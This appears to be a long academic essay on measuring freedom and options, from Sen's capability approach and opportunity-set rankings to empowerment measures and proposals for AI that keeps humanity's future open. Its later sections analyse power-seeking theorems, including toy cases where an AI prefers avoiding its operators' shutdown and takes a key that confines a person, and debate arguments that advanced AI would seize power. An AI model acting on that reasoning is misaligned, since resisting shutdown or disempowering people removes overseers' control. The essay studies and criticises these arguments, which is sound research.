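Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much weight each person's utility gets, and the weights can change which option is best. Suppose Ana and Ben must spend the afternoon together. Ana's utilities are 10 for the library, 0 for the garden and 6 for a table in the courtyard. Ben's are 0, 10 and 6. The sums are 10, 10 and 12, so they should take the table. But Ben's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were all tripled. The sums would then be 10, 30 and 24, and they should go to the garden. Watching Ana and Ben choose can't reveal which scale is right, because both scales predict the same choices, so somebody has to decide how much a gain for one counts against a loss for the other.

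In practice, AI developers often make that decision without saying so. When they fit one reward model to the judgements of many raters, the model tends to reflect the majority's views. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they surveyed did not say whose values they meant. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained an early instruction-following model, were unusually frank in describing its target as the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

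Pooling can also erase differences that matter. Li points out that nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. An average of the two could suit neither job. Edelman and colleagues add that ranking free speech against moderation treats an argument, in which people might persuade one another, as a difference of taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the pooled utility function with standards for each role an AI plays, negotiated by the people affected.

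A defender of Harsanyi can reply that negotiation also involves weights, which depend on who takes part and what happens if the talks fail, and that a sum at least makes the weights visible to everyone. This is a good reply. Anyone who has to choose on behalf of many people faces disagreement among them, whatever they measure.

A structural account can make comparisons between people easier. Heitzig and Potham's measure ignores how strongly anyone feels about a goal, so Ben gains nothing by tripling his numbers. But two bits of power may matter far more to Ana than to Ben, and somebody still has to make the harder judgement of how much a second bit for her should count against a first bit for him. Heitzig and Potham's preference for the weaker person is a view about fairness that people can dispute like any other.

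## Valuing the options a person has: freedom, flexibility and variety

A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may both eat nothing, but only the person who is fasting could have eaten. In his 1987 lecture, Sen used these two cases to argue that a record of what happens to people can miss something important about how well they are doing.

Sen suggests including the available options in the description of the outcome. If a person picks x from an option set S, the outcome is x/S, meaning "x, chosen when S was available". If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, and the person still picks x, the outcome is x/T, which may be worse. Somebody who is fasting loses something when the food runs out, even though they weren't going to eat it, because they can no longer fast.

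This conflicts with a rule that economists usually treat as part of rationality: a person who picks x from a large set should also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper, but no longer wanting to read it once the government bans the rest. The x/S notation removes the inconsistency, because it treats reading *The Times* by choice as a different option from reading it when the others are banned. But nobody can break the rule in that notation, so Sen concludes that the rule isn't much use with or without it.

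### Capability

Sen's capability approach applies the same idea to a whole life. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. Sen judges how well off a person is by their capability set, which contains every combination of functionings they could achieve.

Sen thinks the usual alternatives, measuring what people own or how satisfied they are, can both mislead. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they can't get around equally well. If the disabled person has grown resigned to staying at home and takes pleasure in small things, a measure of satisfaction will barely reflect the difference.

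The choice of measure changes how countries compare. In 1984, income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen admits that life expectancy records how long people lived, not how long they could have lived. He uses it anyway, because almost everybody who has the option of living longer takes it.

Capability also differs from being left alone. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low may not have been interfered with by anyone. Sen points out that many modern famines happened while food was fairly plentiful and property rights were intact, because groups such as landless labourers could no longer afford to eat.

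Sen thinks that nobody can compare two capability sets without judging how much, for example, nourishment matters relative to mobility. Foster notes that Sen also restricts the approach to things that people value "and have reason to value". So the approach requires a view about what is worth doing as well as a list of what people can do. Heitzig and Potham, whose measure of human power is a formal descendant of capability, try to do without most of that view by covering a very wide range of possible goals.

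### What other people would do

Some goods depend on what other people would have done in other circumstances. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that friendship and respect are goods of this kind. Suppose Ben drives Ana to the hospital whenever she needs to go, but would stop if a richer acquaintance wanted his company. Ben is a poor friend to Ana, even though he gives her every lift that a good friend would have given her.

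For Pettit, friendship requires one person to favour another across a range of possible circumstances, including those in which helping is a nuisance. Respect similarly requires others to refrain from interfering across such a range. People lack this respect if they may do as they like only because the powerful happen to approve of their choices, even if nobody ever interferes with them.

The range of circumstances has limits, since a friend who refuses to help with a murder is still a friend, but Pettit does not restrict it to likely ones. If Ben is very unlikely to meet anyone richer than Ana, an expected-utility calculation over lifts to the hospital would give his disloyalty almost no weight. Pettit would still count it as a defect in the friendship.

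A sceptic can answer that Ana cares about Ben's actual character, and that what he would do in other circumstances is only a sign of it. That seems plausible for friendship but less so for respect, because a court or a law may be what protects people from the powerful, and they have reason to want that protection whatever the powerful are like. In either case, nobody could find these goods by counting the futures open to Ana, because they depend on how other people would behave and on a judgement about which circumstances matter.

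Economists who measure freedom usually take a person's option set as given and don't ask why an option is missing. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this work, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) give the example of a person who cannot become a footballer, either because the state bars black players or because the person has a physical handicap. The option set is the same in both cases, but the loss of freedom is arguably greater in the first.

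### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare option sets by the freedom they give, without using anybody's preferences. They proposed three axioms:

- No choice: any two sets with a single option each give the same freedom.
- Some choice: a set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
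- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. In that ranking, set A gives at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A contains at least as many options.

The library, garden and workshop from the earlier example show how the proof works. By the no-choice axiom, the library alone gives as much freedom as the garden alone. Adding the workshop to both keeps them equal, so the library and workshop together give as much freedom as the garden and workshop together. The same step with the other rooms makes all the pairs equal. By the some-choice axiom, the library and garden together give more freedom than the library alone. Adding the workshop to both sides keeps that order, so all three rooms give more freedom than a pair. For larger sets, the proof swaps one option at a time until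 two sets of equal size match, then uses the some-choice axiom to show that any extra options raise the ranking.

Foster weakened the axioms in turn to find which one leads to ranking sets by counting their options. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking that treats all sets as equal. If independence is also weakened, so that adding an option to two sets cannot reverse their order but may produce a tie, sets can also be ranked by counting options up to some limit, such as five, and ignoring the rest. Every ranking still allowed either counts options in some way or ignores them altogether. Foster therefore traces the result to the no-choice axiom, which ranks all single options equally.

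This makes the theorem less surprising than it looks. The theorem still depends on more than the structure of the choice, because someone has to decide what counts as one option.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose a traveller can take a train, and the railway adds an identical train on the next platform, leaving at the same time. If we count the two trains as separate options, the traveller's freedom rises as much as if a ferry service had opened. Counting them as one option avoids this problem, but it returns as soon as the options differ slightly.

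Pattanaik and Xu saw this themselves. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) retells their example, in which having only a train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car. Adding a red car to each set leaves the two sets equal, although the two cars offer much less of a choice than the train and the red car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, because a new option can be very different from everything in one set and nearly the same as something in the other. They called counting "naive" and regarded their theorem as more an impossibility result than a recommendation.

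To fix this, they later proposed sorting a set into groups of similar options and measuring freedom by the smallest number of groups needed. The two cars then form one group. But this rule ignores degrees of similarity, so a blue train and a red bus give as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Measures based on the distances between options seem more promising, but they have their own problems. If freedom depends only on how far apart the two most different options are, people who may express only the most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express moderate ones. Van Hees instead tried to revise the independence condition. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both should increase freedom more in the set that is further from that option. If one set offers more freedom, it should still do so after the addition,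 provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

This leads to a contradiction if the distance to a set means the distance to its nearest member. For example, the options might be holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. The one-week holiday alone and the four-week holiday alone rank equally, since neither offers a choice. If the three-week holiday is added to both, the set with the one-week holiday ranks higher, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. Adding the two-week holiday next doesn't change the ranking, because it is one week away from the nearest member of each set. So the set of one, two and three weeks ranks above the set of two, three and four. But adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite ranking.

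Van Hees found a similar contradiction when the distance to a set is defined as the distance to its furthest member. These results show that some simple ways of building variety into a ranking, using only the distances between options, don't work. The philosopher Ian Carter has argued that variety is unimportant to freedom, but these results don't show that.

### Walking and hopping

Sen's more basic objection was that freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences". Suppose a person would like to walk home from the office. In one case they may walk but not hop on one leg, and in the other they may hop but not walk. Under the no-choice axiom, the two cases offer equal freedom, which Sen called absurd. The some-choice axiom has a similar problem, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of somebody who can already walk.

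Van Hees replies that preferences matter to the value of freedom, while the amount of freedom is a separate question. The distinction is reasonable, and somebody who can only hop may have as many options as somebody who can only walk. But it doesn't help much in judging whose situation is better, which a structural account has to do.

Using the person's own preferences creates a different difficulty, because people who learn to want only what they can get then appear completely free. The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden, who had anticipated many of Pattanaik and Xu's ideas by nearly a decade, instead used the preferences that reasonable people might have in the same position. They proposed that an option adds to freedom if and only if at least one such person would choose it over everything else in the set. They called such an option significant.

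Both principles are attractive, but they conflict with the no-choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Walking is then a significant option, so having both options is better than being able only to hop. Hopping is insignificant, so having both is just as good as being able only to walk. But under the no-choice axiom, being able only to walk is as good as being able only to hop, so having both options would have to be both better than being able only to walk and equally good.

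Which principle to give up depends on why freedom is valuable. If its value lies in getting what people want, the no-choice axiom should be given up, because walking home is better than hopping. On John Stuart Mill's view that choosing develops a person's faculties, the axiom looks right, since neither person has a choice, and the principle about significant options should be given up instead. Sugden noted that adding an obviously superior option to three closely matched ones can leave a person with less to think about.

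### Choosing now for later tastes

If we value sets of options by the chooser's own attitude to them, we don't have to decide what reasonable people want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and one item from it later. He assumed that a person can rank all the sets consistently and never ranks a set below one of its subsets. He also assumed that if some options add nothing to a set, they still add nothing after the set has grown.

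Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks sets as if by the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the options x in A.

Here s is a possible future taste, and U(x, s) is the utility of option x to a person with that taste. For each taste, the formula takes the utility of the best option in the set, then adds up these utilities.

Suppose a diner must choose a restaurant before knowing how hungry they will be. The utilities of the dishes are:

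| | Steak | Fish | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| If hungry | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| If not hungry | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The possible menus then have these values:

| Menu | Best if hungry | Best if not hungry | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fish | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Salad | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Steak and fish | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Fish and salad | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Steak and salad | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 10 |

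Fish makes the best one-dish menu, but it adds nothing to a menu that already offers steak and salad. A second steak adds nothing to any menu that already has steak, so Kreps's formula handles identical options without a measure of similarity. It can also handle near-duplicates, because a blue car adds value to a set with a red one only to the extent that some possible future taste depends on colour.

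The formula does not represent probabilities separately. If the diner's "hungry" numbers were twice as large, hunger might be twice as likely, or a good meal might matter twice as much to a hungry person. The ranking of menus is not enough to tell which.

It doesn't determine how many tastes there are either. The table uses two, but five simpler tastes would produce exactly the same values. Any food is worth 1 to the first taste, something filling (steak or fish) is worth 3 to the second, something light (fish or salad) is worth 3 to the third, red meat is worth 2 to the fourth, and a vegetarian dish is worth 1 to the fifth. Fish alone is then worth 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as before, and steak with salad is still worth 10.

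Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) largely removed this ambiguity. It considers a wider range of choices than Kreps's plain menus, and the extra information makes the set of possible future tastes essentially unique. Its model also allows for people who want fewer options, such as a dieter who would rather eat where there is no cake. This preference violates Kreps's assumption that a set is never worse than its subsets.

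Kreps's theorem requires the diner's own ranking of every possible menu (1,023 menus for ten dishes), not just a list of the available dishes. The diner's possible future tastes are whatever would explain that ranking, whether or not the diner has ever considered them. Defenders of utility accounts can therefore describe a preference for open options as uncertainty about future utility.

### Variety as a sum of attributes

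Each of the five simple tastes picks out an attribute that a menu either has or lacks, and gives it a weight. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure the diversity of any set in the same way. List the attributes that matter, give each a weight, and add up the weights of those that at least one member of the set has:

v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A that some member of S has.

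Each attribute counts only once, even when several options share it. Nehring and Puppe illustrate this with whales, rhinos and sharks in *Diversity*, a later handbook chapter. Suppose the attributes unique to each species are worth 4 in total, being a mammal is worth 3, and being a fish is worth 3. Each species alone is then worth 7. Whales and sharks together are worth 14, but whales and rhinos are worth only 11, because being a mammal counts once for the pair.

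A new option therefore never adds more value to a set than to any of its subsets. Counting options is the special case in which they share no attributes and are all worth the same. Shared attributes resolve the puzzle about the cars. If being a car is worth 5, being a train is worth 5 and each colour of car is worth 0.5, then the red and blue cars together are worth 6, while the train and the red car are worth 10.5, and adding a second, identical train leaves that total unchanged.

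Nehring (1999) found a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, a formula that also recovers the weights of attributes from the values of sets. For the diner, removing the salad from the full menu lowers the menu's value from 10 to 9, so whatever only the salad provides must be worth 1.

The attribute account also explains what went wrong with the Greek holidays. Nehring and Puppe prove that a new member's distance to the nearest existing one measures what it adds only when the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that any two either don't overlap or one contains the other. Biological classes form such a hierarchy, since every mammal is a vertebrate. Holiday lengths don't, because "at least two weeks" and "at most three weeks" overlap and neither contains the other.

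In some cases, no rule based on pairs can give the value of the whole set. Suppose there are three species, and every attribute they have is worth 1. If all three share one attribute and each also has one of its own, each species is worth 2, each pair is worth 3, and the three together are worth 4. If instead each pair shares an attribute that the third species lacks, and there are no other attributes, the single species and the pairs are worth the same as before, but the three together are worth only 3.

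So somebody has to supply the attributes and their weights. Ten species have at most 90 distances between them, counting each direction separately, but 1,023 possible attributes, one for each group of species that might share something. Restricting the attributes to a hierarchy or a line makes the number manageable, but requires a judgment about which similarities matter.

Nehring and Puppe show that the weights can come from a person's preferences between conservation policies, each of which gives different sets of species some chance of surviving. The person's preferences must obey expected utility theory and favour any policy that makes every attribute more likely to survive. The weights then describe what that person values. A biologist who cares only about taxonomy will think whales add more to a world with sharks than to one with rhinos, while a diver who cares mostly about sea life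 will think the opposite.

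## Keeping humanity's future open

The biologist and the diver would save different species, but they don't have to settle their disagreement now if every species survives. Several writers apply this reasoning to civilisation as a whole. People disagree about what the best future would be, and past generations were often badly wrong about it, so these writers want the present generation to keep open the futures that later generations may prefer.

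### An imperative to increase choices

The shortest version comes from the physicist Heinz von Foerster's lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (1973): "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Most of the lecture is about perception, and it argues that the nervous system constructs the world a person perceives. It also argues that each person alone decides how to act and is responsible for that decision.

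This sounds close to the view that nobody else exists. In response, von Foerster imagines a man in a bowler hat who thinks everyone else is a figment of his imagination. The figments are much like him and could think the same of him. If he grants them equal standing, neither he nor they can be the centre of the universe. Logic doesn't force him to grant it, so he has to choose whether to. Von Foerster then states the imperative in a single line, without arguing for it further or saying whose choices should increase, though the example of the man suggests that other people's choices count.

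Von Foerster's later lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), gives more of the reasoning. The rules of arithmetic settle whether a number is even, but no rules settle a question like how the universe began, so people are free to decide it and responsible for what they decide. Von Foerster dislikes hierarchies in which everyone can say they had no choice, and having more choices leaves people with fewer such excuses. His account comes closest in this section to treating openness as a goal, because neither lecture defends choices by their outcomes.

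It would be odd, though, to program the imperative into a machine, because von Foerster thought that telling others "thou shalt" produces moral codes, while ethics consists in telling oneself "I shall". Dodig-Crnkovic points out in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* that he later wished he had addressed the imperative to himself by name. Dodig-Crnkovic was responding to researchers who had interpreted the imperative as a rule for maximising future states, and objected that people still need dialogue to work out which choices are good. Pangaro adds in *Invitation to Recursioning* that von Foerster disliked replacing "choices" with "options", because "options" suggests a large number of arbitrary alternatives, so he probably didn't want people to simply count the alternatives either.

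### Potential and waystations

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines humanity's potential by the set of futures open to it. Extinction would leave only one possible future, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would leave a few more, all of them poor. Ord describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

The word "bad" matters in Ord's definition because a permanent tyranny could leave open an endless variety of wars, palaces and fashions and still be a catastrophe. The number of futures therefore can't be what Ord cares about. The definition also needs a rule for valuing a set of futures. If a set is as good as its best member, a society that could still reach a superb future but almost certainly won't has lost nothing, whereas it has lost a great deal if each future counts in proportion to its probability. Under either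 rule, keeping futures open is a means to reaching good ones, because futures matter for what they contain.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who has worked on related ideas with Ord, uses the term "viatopia" for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A society can work towards this without knowing its final goal, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education is useful. MacAskill thinks that planning an ideal society has a terrible record, but that solving problems one at a time won't be enough if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, creates many huge problems at once.

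MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things a society would want whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Keeping options open appears further down, next to encouraging people to reflect on their values and structuring public debate to favor better arguments. The list also includes enough stability to make these arrangements hard to overturn, which deliberately closes some futures.

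One reader asked for a case in which this approach would lead to different actions than ordinary problem-solving. The challenge is fair, since almost everybody already favours abundance and safety. MacAskill's best example is the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and coordination. The concept shows what is at stake in that choice, but it isn't yet enough to decide between the two options.

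### The argument from self-interest

Von Foerster, Ord and MacAskill are all advising people. The forum essay on preserving optionality argues instead that an advanced AI would keep the future open for its own sake. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with a long future can't predict which abilities, resources or even goals will matter to it later.
2. Closing an option before knowing whether it will matter is therefore usually a mistake.
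3. So the agent should avoid irreversible actions, unless doing nothing would close off more.
4. Other minds and cultures produce ideas that the agent couldn't produce alone, and coercing or eliminating them closes the futures they would have opened.
5. So the agent has a reason to leave humans free.
6. The agent won't edit this reason out of itself, because doing so would damage its own prospects.

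The argument makes human safety depend on novelty, and it also requires a way to measure optionality. The essay admits that nobody has one and that this may be fatal to the proposal.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. An agent may well be unsure which resources it will need, but on the usual view, an agent whose goals might change should try to prevent the change. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, which is worse by its present standards. Only an agent that thinks its present goals may be mistaken has a reason to leave room for new ones. Designers might build an agent to doubt its goals, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

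The bigger gap is between steps 3 and 4, where the argument moves from futures open to the agent to futures open to everyone. An agent can want many options for itself and few for others, as a chess player does. The essay tries to close the gap with novelty. This has some support from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. But an AI could protect a few inventive people and control everybody else.

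### Empowering other people

Jacob Cannell's forum post "Empowerment is (almost) all we need" avoids this gap by making other people's options the AI's goal from the start. Cannell restates the argument in a comment on *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*, an essay that proposes an alternative. Suppose a person's utility is Σ rᵗu(Wₜ), where Wₜ is the state of the world at time t and r is a discount factor. As r approaches 1, the person cares almost as much about the distant future as about today. Cannell argues that even people with very different tastes then have similar best plans, because all of these plans begin with gaining control over the future. An AI could therefore serve someone's long-term interests by increasing their empowerment, without knowing what they will want.

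Cannell sees three problems. People care about others as well as themselves, they aren't perfectly patient, and somebody has to combine the interests of many people. Cannell proposes that the AI learn people's short-term wants directly and empower every agent in the world, weighting each by the evidence that it is an agent.

The reply raises the concern that such an AI would treat everyone as a perfectly far-sighted version of themselves. The AI might stop someone from retiring to a hut in the mountains, because hermits give up a lot of options. The reply proposes that the AI instead maximise the diversity of states of the universe over its whole history. Diversity depends on how different the states are, so the string 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010. The reply's example ranking of priorities puts empowering others last, after diversity, optionality for the universe and cooperation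 within ecosystems.

The objection about the hermit is a good one, but the remedy is worse than the problem. Cannell's proposal at least makes people the beneficiaries, whereas the remedy would make the hermit's freedom to go to the mountains depend on what a hermit adds to the variety of the universe. The AI might be too uncertain about this to interfere, as the reply suggests, but nothing in the goal guarantees it.

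### Whose options an agent protects

The gap in the forum argument is easier to see with a formula. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward, discounted by γ, that the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

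Suppose an AI can enter a laboratory with two connected rooms or let its operators switch it off.

```
start ──> off (stays there)

start ──> room A <──> room B   (can stay in either)
```

If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an AI that is off has a POWER of 1/2, because it collects the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. From room A, the AI can settle in the better of two rooms. The higher of two random rewards averages 2/3, so its POWER there is 2/3. With k connected rooms, its POWER is k/(k + 1).

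A very patient AI prefers to be off only if "off" has the highest reward of the three states, which happens a third of the time. The general proof works by swapping the rewards of "off" and room A. This pairs each reward function that ranks "off" highest with one that ranks room A highest, under which the AI prefers the laboratory. If room B has the highest reward, the AI prefers the laboratory both before and after the swap. So, whatever the three rewards are, the AI prefers the laboratory under most ways of rearranging them.

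Suppose a person is also in the laboratory, and there is only one key to the door between the rooms. Whoever holds the key has a POWER of 2/3, while the other is confined to one room and has a POWER of 1/2. An AI that maximizes its own options takes the key.

The forum essay would answer that a free person discovers things. Suppose the person will find new rooms and open them to the AI if it leaves the key alone. One new room brings the AI to 2/3, which is no better than taking the key. Two bring it to 3/4, so it should leave the key alone. If the person runs out of discoveries, or the AI learns to make them itself, the AI should take the key.

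The theorems cover one agent at a time. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. One later experiment put two simulated agents, standing for a human and an AI, on a three-by-three grid, with rewards that depended on where both stood. The human learned first, and the AI then learned the best response to the human's fixed behaviour. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs across positions was about −0.5, so positions that gave one more POWER tended to give the other less, even though neither could block the other's way. On average, this conflict disappeared only once the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. The figures depend on a tiny world and a human who never adapts to the AI, but they show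 that two agents can come into conflict even when their goals are not opposed.

### How much the theorems predict

These results became part of a wider argument that advanced AI would seize power from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught.

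Thorstad then applies the same counting to a case where the "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of connected states in which the AI does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has seven states and the only alternatives are the two rooms, Dreamland contains the best state for seven out of nine random reward functions. By the same reasoning, most patient AIs would enter Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to neutralise them. Defenders can reply that a clever AI would notice that the dream states are all much the same, but then they can no longer treat shutdown as unattractive just because it is a single state. This is the near-duplicates problem from the ranking of option sets, and it affects the forum argument too.

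Thorstad's other main objection concerns the swapped rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a mathematical counterpart with the two values swapped. That doesn't make the person likely to rob her, because neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

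This is a strong reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. GPT-4o, which Thorstad admits was far from the best model, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do during a long task.

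The objection weakens the forum essay at least as much. If counting futures can't predict that AIs will take power, it can't predict that they will leave humanity's options open either.

Tarsney defends a more modest version of the power-seeking claim. Power is useful for most goals, but we can't always rank agents' choices by power without knowing something about their goals. For example, imagine ten possible outcomes and two offers. The first lets an agent choose between two of the outcomes. The second depends on a coin toss. On heads, the agent chooses among six outcomes, and on tails, it gets one fixed outcome.

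| | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if only one outcome will do | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of success if all but one will do | 100% | 95% |

The figures are based on each outcome being equally likely to be the special one. An agent with a very specific goal should take the coin toss, and one with an easily satisfied goal should take the sure choice. Sometimes, then, no ranking of the offers holds for every goal, so the difficulty of measuring optionality is not only practical. Tarsney thinks the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome for certain would gain nothing from either offer, whatever it wanted.

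### If the target is narrow

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether humanity's own goal is specific or easygoing. It defines a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best humanity could realistically reach, and a "mostly-great" future as one at least 50% as good. The essay compares reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an island, which may succeed because the island is large or because the crew steers well. Forethought argues that the island is probably small, meaning that only a narrow range of possible futures is mostly great.

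Forethought argues that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. Its test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war, environmental destruction or much animal suffering. Even this world could contain a serious moral mistake that hardly anyone notices. Suppose it is full of conscious digital beings. Owning them like software may be a grave injustice. But if they can all vote, they may take control of society once they outnumber humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

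A toy model shows how single flaws could matter so much. In it, a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of five independent factors, with every score equally likely, and its value is the product of those scores. The average future has a value of 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that.

This result depends mostly on multiplying the five scores. If the value of a future is their average instead, the 99.9th percentile is 0.87, and about 69% of futures reach half of it. So the disagreement is partly about whether one bad flaw ruins a future or only makes it somewhat worse. Forethought acknowledges that its position is demanding, since it implies that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble, which gives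 them some reason to doubt the model.

If the model is roughly right, openness alone achieves little. A society that could still reach every future but drifted into one at random would get 0.03 on average. If it could recognise a future at the 99th percentile and steer towards it, it would get 0.28. To do that, it needs both the options and the knowledge of which one to choose, which is presumably why MacAskill's list includes reflection and good debate as well as optionality.

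### When to close an option

Keeping options open also has a downside. Suppose a country must adopt one of two constitutions, worth 10 and 4, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 7 on average. If a year of debate gives the country an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the average rises to 8.8, so the debate is worthwhile if a year without a constitution loses less than 1.8 in value. If a second year raises the chance only to 85%, it adds just 0.3. The country should eventually stop debating and choose, even though it might still choose wrongly.

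Some options also disappear while people wait. Forethought expects the first settlers of space to claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach. If people refuse to decide who may claim those resources, whoever moves fastest could take them. Some environmentalists would welcome setting them aside as a nature reserve, but people who want flourishing lives there would consider that a vast waste. Forethought also warns that a society can grow so afraid of moral error that it becomes meddling and paranoid, and loses the freedom it needs to improve.

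Commitments can create options too. A landlord who signs a five-year lease gives up the option of evicting the tenant next month, and the tenant can now put a child in the local school and take a job nearby. Similarly, a constitution that protects free speech takes options away from governments so that citizens have more. Adding up everyone's options regardless of who holds them could miss why such leases and constitutions are valuable.

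Under the forum essay's rule, an AI should intervene only when acting would close substantially fewer futures than doing nothing. To apply this rule to the lease, the AI would have to compare the option the landlord loses with the ones the tenant gains, so it would need a measure of what each of them can bring about.

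## Measuring how much people can bring about

To weigh the landlord's loss against the tenant's gain, an AI could measure how much each of them can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of this kind in *Empowerment* (2005), with robots and animals in mind. They wanted one aim that would suit any agent, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new utility function for every task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Othello players had similarly found that the player with more available moves is usually better off.

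### Actions as messages

Counting the available actions is a poor measure of control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of a channel from information theory. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, sometimes with errors. Here the agent's actions are the signal, and the agent's own sensors receive it some steps later. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry into the later sensor reading:

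empowerment = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over the probabilities of the actions.

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the sequence of actions A and the later reading S. It equals the uncertainty about S minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A.

The visitor in the courtyard reaches the maximum by choosing each of the three doors a third of the time. The uncertainty about which room they end up in is then log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Knowing the door removes all of that uncertainty, so the visitor has 1.58 bits of empowerment, which matches the count of options. If the signs are unreliable, and the visitor ends up in the room they chose 80% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, knowing their choice still leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Their empowerment drops to 0.66 bits. If the guard rolls a die to decide the room, their empowerment is zero because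 their choices make no difference.

Empowerment depends on what the sensors register and how many steps ahead it is measured. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hand counts too. The visitor at the gate has 1 bit of empowerment one step ahead, since they can be in the courtyard or the library. Two steps ahead, they have 1.58 bits if the sensor registers only the room, and 2 bits if it also registers whether the door is locked. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including a sensor that selects which parts of the future state count. The designer therefore still has to solve the near-duplicates problem, and does so by choosing the sensor.

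### Empowering somebody else

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to protect anyone else's interests, as the laboratory key example showed. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot should also maximise a human's empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani hoped to get some of the same effect without the robot having to understand words like "harm".

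In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The robot scores highest by standing in the beam, because the person can then reach more places. It has no reason to do this until the person is close enough for the beam to limit where they can go. Standing right next to the person scores badly, because the robot is in the way. To keep the robot responsive, they add a term for how much the person's actions affect what the robot perceives. A robot that always reacts to a gesture in the same way scores well on this term, and the person can learn to use the gesture as a command.

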